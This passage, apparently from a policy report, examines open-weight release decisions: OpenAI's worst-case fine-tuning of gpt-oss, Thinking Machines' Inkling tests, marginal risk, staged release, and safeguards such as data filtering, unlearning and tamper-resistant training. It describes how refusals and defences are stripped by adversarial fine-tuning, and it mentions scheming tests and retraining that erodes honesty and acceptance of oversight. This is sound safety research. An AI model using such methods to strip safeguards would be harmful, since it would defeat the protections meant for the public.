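Microsoft has taken the opposite approach to OpenAI with some of the same models. In February 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, said that existing customers could continue to fine-tune both models. Hundreds of customers were using fine-tuned versions of them. Microsoft had already promised in 2025 to keep running fine-tuned models for some time after their base models were retired. Two customers who fine-tune the same base model on the same data can therefore lose access to their fine-tuned models on different dates, depending on which company hosts them.

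The provider of a closed model has a strong reason to keep the fine-tuned version on its own servers. A complete fine-tuned copy of Gemini would contain nearly everything in Gemini, so letting a customer download it would give away the original too. An adapter alone would reveal much less, but it would be useless without the original model, so in practice the customer depends on the provider to run either one.

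Customers can download an open base model, so they need only the adapter to run the fine-tuned version anywhere. When Thinking Machines Lab launched its Tinker service in October 2025, customers could train adapters for open models on the company's computers and download them. The French company Mistral, which publishes many of its models, launched a hosted fine-tuning service in 2024, along with free code for customers who preferred to train on their own machines. Together AI advertises *Together Post-Training* as a way to make custom models "you own" by training open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi with examples or reinforcement learning. Customers write the training procedure, and Together runs the machines.

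A customer who "owns" a fine-tuned model may have a legal right to it, a copy of the file, or both. A buyer should therefore ask whether it can download the adapter or the full weights, in what format, and whether it can still do so after closing its account. A download turns the service into a full handoff. The provider has already screened the data and tested the model, but its runtime safeguards no longer apply.

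If the base model is open, refusing the download would not have prevented this, because the customer could have trained its own copy from the start. The provider's checks still protect people who use the model through its service. If the pharmacy chain plans to download the weights, it should budget from the beginning for its own filters and records, and for staff to monitor them.

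## Deciding whether to publish a model's weights

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so the developer has to assess the danger beforehand. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no commonly adopted standard for this decision, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They criticise Meta for releasing the weights of its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

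OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind the Tinker fine-tuning service, have both explained how they decided. Their accounts, and a framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, suggest taking the decision in this order:

1. Assume that someone will train away the refusals and switch off the filters.
2. Measure what the model can do in that state, after a serious attempt to make it dangerous.
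3. Compare the result with what people can already get elsewhere.
4. Consider how well society could absorb the harm that remains.
5. Choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports.

A developer that skips the first step will compare the wrong model, because it will be testing one that still refuses.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing the gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the larger one to be as dangerous as it could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a similar model from scratch.

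The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, and did not release either.

The team trained the biology version of gpt-oss to search the web while working on biology questions. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, so the team had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into real instructions and trained gpt-oss to spot them. The team compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 without refusals, which represented what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it.

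| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge: multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in laboratory instructions | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response: long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
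| TroubleshootingBench: explaining failed experiments, using 52 sets of instructions that are not online | 80th percentile of 12 biologists | Worse | Better, by more than chance would explain |

The third test shows why evaluators have to remove a model's refusals before measuring its capabilities. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it scored above the expert baseline.

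SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, where the model's score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The team also set up five simulated networks that took several steps in sequence to attack, and no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures had little to do with hacking and came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or giving up on promising approaches too early.

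Repeated attempts would help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably not while trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI rates a model's biology capability "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating a known biological threat. The company had already judged o3 to be below that level. Because the fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The researchers thought the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered. Their results contributed to the decision to publish.

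### What the test could not show

OpenAI argues that gpt-oss is weaker than o3 and that o3 is below High capability. Outsiders can examine the evidence for the first claim, but not the standard used for the second. METR (2025), which reviewed the test's methods under a non-disclosure agreement, points out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline in every biology test but one, ProtocolQA, out of four. The claim that o3 is below High therefore depended heavily on that one test. METR asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not say what they were.

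METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR could propose only changes that would take no more than 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for honest purposes and publish the result, which attackers could then build on.

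Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Their training data was fairly small and contained no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model only simple tools and did not try further pretraining on biology. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, so a score shows how well a model handles a difficult step, not whether a person could carry out the whole plan.

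The researchers also did not fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. This makes the finding of a small added risk more convincing, but it also means the test did not establish how dangerous the models already in circulation could become if fine-tuned.

These gaps limit what a good result can prove. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A failed attempt to make a model dangerous is still useful evidence, and the harder the testers tried, the more useful it is. OpenAI used its best internal training methods, which few attackers could have matched at the time.

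That advantage will shrink. The weights of gpt-oss stay the same, but training methods improve, newer models can write better training data, and better tools can let an old model finish tasks it previously couldn't. The attack also gets cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford report's estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year. At that rate, computing that cost $1 million in 2025 would cost about $168,000 in 2030.

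A developer shouldn't treat its pre-release test result as a permanent upper limit on what a model can do, because newer methods may get more out of the same weights. Those gains may not matter much if attackers prefer a newer open model by then. The developer could still repeat the test with them a year or two later. This would not bring the weights back, but it would show how far the first test fell short, and the developer could allow for that in its next release.

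### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines published Inkling on 15 July 2026. The model is too large for an ordinary computer because even its compressed version needs 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. But other companies also run it as an online service, so people can use it without owning the hardware.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's decision for Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. The company used three kinds of test. Its own staff checked what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could apply it. They also checked how the models responded to harmful requests, including when the models had tools, and whether they could tell harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open models.

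Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested.

The third kind of test was a fine-tuning study to find the worst the models could do. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the company used versions of Inkling with suppressed refusals to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

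Inkling's general scores make this plausible. It scored 63.8% on a test of command-line work, while GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.AI, scored 82.7%. An attacker looking for the most capable open model would have had little reason to switch to Inkling. The same model card reports that Inkling scored 78.0% on a test of responses to adversarial prompts, compared with 36.0% for the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. That difference should matter to a company choosing a model for its product, but it matters little in deciding whether to publish the weights, because an attacker can train the refusals away.

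The conclusion is relative, so if GLM 5.2 could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, Inkling might be nearly as dangerous and still add no material risk. The four outside organisations tested different subjects, and one team covered weapons and hacking. A model that can do nothing new may also make an existing form of harm easier. Thinking Machines says it considered this because Inkling accepts images and sound and is easy to customise, but ease of use is harder to measure than ability.

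### Added risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on marginal risk, the researchers' term for how much a release increases the danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is sensible to consider because if ten equally capable models are available for download, withholding an eleventh protects almost nobody and deprives people of its benefits.

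Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can add up. Suppose experts score 54% on a test of dangerous skill and the best open model scores 40%. If every developer follows the rule that a new model may add no more than two points, the best open model could match the experts after seven releases without anyone breaking the rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this effect, and so do Wallace and colleagues, although they used the argument from added risk themselves.

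One reply is to set a fixed ceiling on danger, above which a developer does not publish a model even if rivals have already published similar ones. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as added risk for this reason. Developers could also compare each new model with what was available on a fixed date, which would show the accumulated increase in risk. Tse and colleagues suggest periodically reviewing whether the overall trend in capability has changed the right threshold for release.

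Supporters of publication can answer that a ceiling achieves little if only some developers respect it, because a company that holds back gives up the benefits of releasing its model while attackers download a rival's. This argument is strong for a developer whose model is well behind the best open one, as Inkling was, but much weaker for the leading developer, whose release sets the baseline that everyone else will cite. OpenAI was partly in the lead, since gpt-oss did better than the other open models on one of the four biology tests.

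It also matters whether the baseline includes closed models. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 on the assumption that an attacker could get around o3's safeguards. But a closed model's developer can still cut that attacker off, so counting the model as "already available" treats the attacker's access as permanent when it isn't.

### Why open weights need stricter triggers

Harm need not rise as much as capability if defences also improve. Tse and colleagues account for this in their framework, which weighs four factors together.

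| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model and who oversees it | People can run it anywhere, with no provider watching |
| Threat source | The people, mistakes and faults that could cause harm | Attackers of every skill level get access at once |
| Enabling capability | The abilities that make a particular harm possible | Testers must count the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it |
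| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders get the model too, but may not adapt in time |

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Weights that are too dangerous to publish this year could therefore become acceptable to publish later, once software companies have patched their products or DNA suppliers have begun checking orders for dangerous sequences.

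The framework's capability limit is lower for open models than for closed ones because a closed model's provider can still stop some misuse. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a closed model, and filters and bans stop 950 of them. If the provider published the weights, all 1,000 could go ahead. To keep the expected harm the same, the attempts that went ahead would have to do one-twentieth as much damage on average, even if publication attracted no new attackers.

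Publishing a model's weights would probably attract some people who want to remove its safeguards. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and note that these groups help one another. A professional team can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards and share the modified copy, which an ordinary user then only needs to download. So it is not very reassuring that most people couldn't do the fine-tuning themselves.

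The framework sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for modified copies, so the developer can publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. The yellow zone covers risks that are tolerable only with extra protection. Much of that protection depends on the developer running the model as a service, so for open weights Tse and colleagues recommend a restricted or staged release instead. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, nobody can recall it, and others have to deal with the consequences.

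This is a better guide than a capability score alone, but it leaves much to the developer's judgement. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" and do not say how much lower the limit for open models should be. Resilience is especially hard to judge because the developer publishes to every country at once, and some are far less prepared than others. The framework also leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open weights make this worse. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, publishes models itself, so it knows the practical problems first-hand but also has a commercial interest in a standard that its own releases can meet.

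### What people gain from open weights

Some research requires access to a model's internal numbers. Thinking Machines credits such access with showing how shallow refusals are. Researchers found that they could remove refusals by changing a single direction in those numbers, and that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Attackers can use these findings, but so can people trying to build sturdier safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the strongest of its time.

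Outsiders can also test whether a published model behaves as its developer claims, without needing the developer's permission or risking that the developer changes the model partway through. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, so patients' questions stay in the building and staff can keep using the model when the internet fails. People who speak a language with little commercial value can adapt the model themselves when no large company would do it for them.

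Another consideration is dependence on a few suppliers. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that customers can rent), and only 30 of those had regions with the chips that AI needs. The United States and China together had 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. For most governments, the realistic options are to adapt someone else's published model or to send their data abroad. Those that rely on a model hosted abroad can lose access to it, as foreign nationals did when the June 2026 order barred them from Fable 5.

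Gomes goes further and argues that restricting open weights may reduce safety, because people will move to unsupervised channels. His evidence here is weaker. He cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The smuggling shows that people evade hardware controls, and the survey concerns tools banned at work, but neither shows what people would do if a developer kept a particular model on its own servers. His claim that restriction works better if people have an affordable, supervised alternative is more convincing.

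A developer can provide some of these benefits without publishing the weights. It can give selected researchers full access to a model's internals, though it then chooses who examines its work. A private installation can keep a hospital's data on site. Independence from the supplier, however, requires a copy that the supplier cannot take back.

### Publishing in stages

OpenAI made staged release widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. In February it published a small version and held back the full model, citing the risk of misuse. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could not undo any of these releases, because each one gave the public a new set of weights.

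Developers now more often begin with access they can withdraw. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more people access, including through an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines used a simpler process for Inkling-Small. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on 15 July that the company was previewing the model and would release its weights after testing. The company released them on 30 July, according to its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

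Thinking Machines proposes a purpose for each stage. Defenders would get early access so that they can patch their systems before attackers can use the model. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model to build protections, and vetted safety researchers could study its internals. The public would get monitored access before any release of the weights. The company says the stages need not end in publication, and that a model it holds back today may become safe enough to publish later.

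A trial period with no observed misuse is only weak evidence that a model's weights are safe to publish. Suppose 100,000 people use a hosted model and the provider, which would notice any serious misuse, sees none. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, or about 90 people among 3 million users of the published model. The trial also measures how people behave when they know the provider can see their requests and close their accounts. It provides little evidence of what they would do in private, so it can't replace a worst-case fine-tuning test.

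Staging also helps only if the developer is prepared to stop. Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or what should halt the process, though it plans to publish criteria. Other developers could write down their own criteria before the first stage begins, such as a score on a named test or a type of misuse that would lead them to keep the weights on their servers. Inkling-Small went from preview to publication in 15 days, which would have left little time to decide what counted as a bad result.

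## Building safeguards into weights that others can retrain

A safeguard trained into a published model is only as effective as it is hard to remove. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so they see the practical goal as making harmful retraining sufficiently difficult.

Developers have tried four methods: training the model to refuse, keeping dangerous material out of its pretraining data, training knowledge out of a finished model ("unlearning"), and preparing the model to resist later tampering. Researchers often measure how many training steps a safeguard lasts. In each step, the software runs a small batch of examples through the model and updates the weights once.

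### Refusal training

During post-training, a developer teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It either trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals or trains it to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. The developer doesn't need to control pretraining, so it can do this to a base model that another company made.

Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place, so it is easy to reverse. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone it within dozens of steps. The model also remains fully capable afterward, as Wallace and colleagues found with gpt-oss.

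A model's refusals still stop someone who runs the weights as the developer published them, but people have already shared thousands of text models that they fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards.

### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can instead remove dangerous text before the model learns from it. Only an organisation that trains a base model from scratch can do this, and it may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long training run.

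The most thorough public experiment comes from EleutherAI (a research group), UK AISI and the University of Oxford. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the text. For the others, they removed documents about biology that could also help someone make a biological weapon.

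The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. It flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents and kept the rest. A small classifier could then identify which flagged documents to remove, using less than 1% as much computing as the training itself. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, including many harmless ones.

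The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless knowledge, such as virology and laboratory methods. They did not test whether the models could help make a weapon. A model can do well on this kind of test without having the knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, while random guessing among four options scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of general knowledge or reasoning.

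The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on biology documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining, withstanding more than ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers add in post-training.

That is a large improvement, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not very much, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

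The protection failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read the passage without the model's help. This is a good answer for a single fact but a weaker one for a long project, where a model might read hundreds of papers and combine them in ways a novice could not. A model that lacks knowledge of the field may still be at a disadvantage there, since human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

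It is also unclear how well the result carries over to the strongest models. The experiment used small models without chat training and covered only one dangerous subject. A larger model may learn more from each document, so a few documents that the filter misses could matter more. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss did not work. Developers often don't report in their model cards how much data they removed, which makes it hard to find out why one filter succeeds and another fails.

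### Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills

In October 2026 Moonshot filtered out material on hacking skills at a later stage, during the post-training of its new open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the company's Kimi blog, the model is a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. This filtering could not affect what K3 had already learned in pretraining.

Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the skill to security tasks in reinforcement learning and to security-related text in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more selective data. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

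It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for this model and two other open models.

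| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without filtering, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points over K3, and filtering took away only about a sixth of that gain. (In a US government evaluation, NIST gave K3 a similar score of 32%, but on a different test, so the two figures do not confirm each other.)

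The effect was probably small because hacking depends on skills the company wanted the model to keep. A model that can read a large program, find a bug and run tools to fix it already has much of what it needs to exploit one. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between offensive and defensive skills as an unsolved problem for filtering.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Consistent with that aim, the company says K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models. But the scores describe the model before anyone else has retrained it, so they don't show how long the reduction in hacking ability would last. It may not last long, because plenty of security material is public and the model can already solve four tasks in five.

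### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to get the effect of filtering on a model that already exists. The developer collects examples of the knowledge it wants to remove and the knowledge it wants to keep, then trains the model to do badly on the unwanted material without losing the rest. It can do this in post-training, which helps if it discovers a danger only after pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues tested one such method, circuit breaking. It scrambles the internal numbers a model produces when it processes dangerous text and leaves those for harmless text unchanged. Before any retraining, it worked about as well as filtering, doing better on the ordinary multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder version.

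After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the biology the safeguards targeted, the models with circuit breaking quickly recovered the knowledge, while the filtered models did not. The articles did not teach that knowledge, so it must have stayed in the weights of the models with circuit breaking. Testing a published model without retraining it can therefore make suppressed knowledge look missing. Casper and colleagues report that unlearning, like refusal training, has typically failed within dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

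Unlike filtering, circuit breaking made the models worse at using dangerous information in the prompt. Models with both protections resisted some attacks better than models with only one. None of the models withstood retraining combined with a prompt that contained the answer.

The team also tried teaching the models false information. It had an AI model rewrite the biology documents with errors, then mixed the rewritten versions into the last part of pretraining. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

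### Training against simulated tampering

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model resist harmful retraining by simulating that retraining in advance. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model, trains the copy for a few steps to be harmful, and measures how harmful it has become. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same retraining would do less damage, and repeats the process many times. This requires control of post-training and enough computing power to run the simulated attacks.

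The goal can be written as a formula:

Choose θ to minimise: [the largest H(a(θ)) for any a in A] + λ × L(θ)

- θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, which the developer can adjust.
- A is the set of retraining runs that the developer simulates, and a is any one of them.
- a(θ) is the model after that run, and H measures how harmful it is.
- L measures how much ordinary performance the safeguard costs.
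- λ (lambda) sets how heavily the developer counts that cost. With a low value, the model may become hard to misuse but also not much use for anything else.

Suppose the developer simulates three retraining runs, after which the model answers 5%, 10% and 60% of harmful requests. The formula uses only the 60%, because an attacker would choose that run. A developer that used the average, 25%, could lower it to 20% by bringing the two weaker runs down to 0%, but the attacker could still get answers to 60% of harmful requests.

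In practice, developers may settle for the average over the simulated attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a well-known method that does this, called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). In TAR, H measures how strongly the retrained model favors harmful answers over refusals, and L combines errors on harmless text with how far the model's internal numbers have moved from their original values.

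Even minimising the worst case would protect a developer only against the runs in A, because the training software adjusts the weights only in response to damage it measures in simulated runs. Real attackers can use other data, train for longer or change the model without training it. In Kuo and colleagues' experiments with TAR, each simulated attack lasted between 4 and 16 steps. The developer can add more runs, but Casper and colleagues point out that testing every possible attack would take far too much computing.

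Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and another defence, SEAM, on Llama 3.1 8B. SEAM links harmful and ordinary abilities, so that retraining the model for harm should also damage its general performance. The researchers used attacks that needed little compute and no fine-tuning. This table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered before and after the more effective of two attacks.

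| Test | Llama without an added defence | Llama with SEAM | Llama with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM made the model look very safe before the attack but gave it little protection afterwards. TAR held up better, but its results are harder to interpret. Before any attack, the model answered more of HarmBench's harmful requests with TAR than without it. The paper also gives conflicting figures for TAR after what should be the same attack (68% and 62% on AdvBench, 77% and 33% on HarmBench). The scoring favoured the attacker, because a request counted as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked. Both defences generally made the model worse at following ordinary instructions.

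When the researchers included one of their attacks in the defensive training, the attacks succeeded 10% to 20% less often. Widening A helped, but most of the weakness remained. Kuo and colleagues think the underlying problem is that these defences leave harmful knowledge from pretraining in the weights, where an attacker can reach it without teaching the model anything new.

Developers of such defences often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, even the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Methods that lasted longer tended to make the model lose much of its general knowledge or fluency. A buyer should therefore trust a durability test more when it was run by people who did not help build the defence.

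### Stating how durable a safeguard is

The data, computing and skill that an attacker would need are a better measure of effort than the number of training steps alone, because ten thousand steps may take less than a day. The table describes these requirements for the 2023 ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo and for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

| | Refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Filtered biology models |
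|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 harmful examples | 24,453 scientific documents |
| Computing | Less than $0.20 | 34 GPU hours (17 hours on two high-end chips) |
| Skill | Writing the examples and using an online service | Running a fine-tuning job, plus biological expertise to collect the documents |
| Result | The model no longer reliably refused | The models still resisted |

At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, 34 GPU hours would cost $136. Collecting the data could cost far more. The documents came from a project that spent over $200,000 on datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training data. Dangerous material could be harder to obtain than the fairly harmless documents in this experiment. The researchers say that little is known about how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the harm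 it can do.

As with OpenAI's worst-case test, a failed attack proves less than a successful one. Even if a model withstood 10,000 steps of retraining in a test, another attacker might succeed with 10,000 or fewer.

Only one group also has to pay to remove a safeguard, because it can then share the retrained model. If a team spends $20,000 restoring a model's dangerous knowledge and 10,000 people download the result, the cost comes to $2 per person. A developer should therefore compare the cost of reversal with the budget of the most capable group likely to share its work, not with a typical user's budget.

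A model's size gives some protection apart from safety training. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits the risk mainly to well-resourced attackers. K3.1 Pro, with nearly 3 trillion weights, is one of these models. But cheaper hardware and hosted training services are lowering this barrier.

Suppose the developer of the invented medical assistant has filtered out material on undetectable poisons. It could publish a statement like this: "Two experienced engineers trained the model on 20,000 expert documents for 500 GPU hours. Its score on our poisons test rose from 30% to 34%. The same model without filtering scores 62%." A reader could then judge whether a likely attacker has more skill, data or computing time than the engineers had. The developer should give a separate result for the model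 with a search tool, since filtering may make little difference when the model can look the material up.

### Missing knowledge and trained dispositions

The filtering experiment suggests that specialised knowledge can be hard to restore once a developer has kept it out of a model. A plausible reason is that a few examples of answering questions won't teach a model a laboratory method it has never learned. Somebody has to find the facts and put them into the training data.

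Refusal, honesty and acceptance of human oversight are different, because they concern what a model does with abilities it already has. An honest model can still write a false sentence, and needs to be able to in order to write fiction or explain a common mistake. Retraining only has to make one kind of answer more likely than another, without teaching the model a new ability. In 2023, ten examples were enough to do this for refusals.

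Other researchers had trained models on text filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful content. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered text. One proposed explanation is that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on some of these models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They hypothesise that filtering works for precise facts found in a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. The results so far fit this hypothesis.

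The division isn't clean. Hacking skill is neither a list of facts nor a disposition, and Moonshot's filtering reduced it only slightly. Casper and colleagues also cite work in which filtering out a whole field gave durable protection but filtering out a niche scientific topic did not. Models can sometimes work out a missing fact from related material, and filtering out only a narrow topic leaves more of that material in the training data. A developer's claim to have removed dangerous data is therefore stronger when the missing subject is broad and hard to infer from anything else.

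Some evidence suggests that a disposition can partly survive an attack. On BeaverTails, the model with TAR answered 26% of harmful requests after Kuo and colleagues' attack, while the model without it answered 85%, so TAR had preserved much of the tendency to refuse. But they tested only one kind of attack on a fairly small model, and the results on the other tests were worse or contradictory.

The experiments also measured refusals rather than honesty or acceptance of oversight, so they don't show that all dispositions are equally fragile. Refusal training is shallow, and developers usually add it late. A habit of honesty learned from many kinds of task, starting in pretraining, might be harder to remove. Casper and colleagues suggest that tamper-resistant training could work better if developers ran it for longer or during pretraining.

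A developer could test this by retraining its model separately on ordinary business data and on examples that reward deception, measuring honesty at regular intervals. For comparison, it would need a second model without the special training. To test acceptance of oversight, the developer could check whether the retrained model still lets people correct or stop it, including when the model has reason to think nobody is watching. The developer would have to judge the model by what it does, because a model that has become dishonest may still describe itself as honest.

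The medical assistant shows why such a test would matter to a buyer. Suppose the developer has trained it to admit uncertainty and to defer when a pharmacist overrules it. A pharmacy chain downloads the weights and retrains the assistant with a scoring rule that rewards quick, confident answers. The chain doesn't intend to make the assistant less honest, but the rule tends to have that effect. Unless the developer has measured how much retraining these behaviors can withstand, it can claim them only for the weights it published.

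## Supplying a model on phones and personal computers

When a company supplies a model on phones, the weights are stored on each phone and run on its chips, which makes the phone's owner the host. But the device maker may still decide which version runs, which filters are used with it and which apps can use it. Someone who installs an open model, such as the smaller gpt-oss, on a laptop can make all those decisions themselves.

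### Built-in models and models that users install

Digital signatures account for much of the difference. A device maker signs each system update with a secret key, and the device installs the update only if the signature is valid. A skilled owner might copy the built-in model and retrain it on another computer, but couldn't easily make the phone's own features use the altered version or install it on other people's phones. By contrast, a program for running open models will usually load any compatible file the user gives it.

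| | Model built into the operating system | Open weights that the user installs |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the weights | Device maker, through a signed update | User |
| Filters | Built in, and the device maker decides whether apps can loosen them | None, unless the user or an app adds some |
| Access for apps | Device maker can set terms and reject apps | Any program that can open the file |
| Adapters | Device maker can allow, restrict or end them | Anyone can train and share them |
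| Correcting a fault | Device maker, once the device installs the update | User, by finding and installing a better version |

An open model in an app distributed through an app store falls between the two columns, because the store can reject or remove the app, but the app's developer chooses the model and its filters.

Both kinds of model can keep answering without a network connection, so no outsider can be sure of stopping them. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which relies on filters that OpenAI runs, excludes edge devices.

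### Who trained Apple's models

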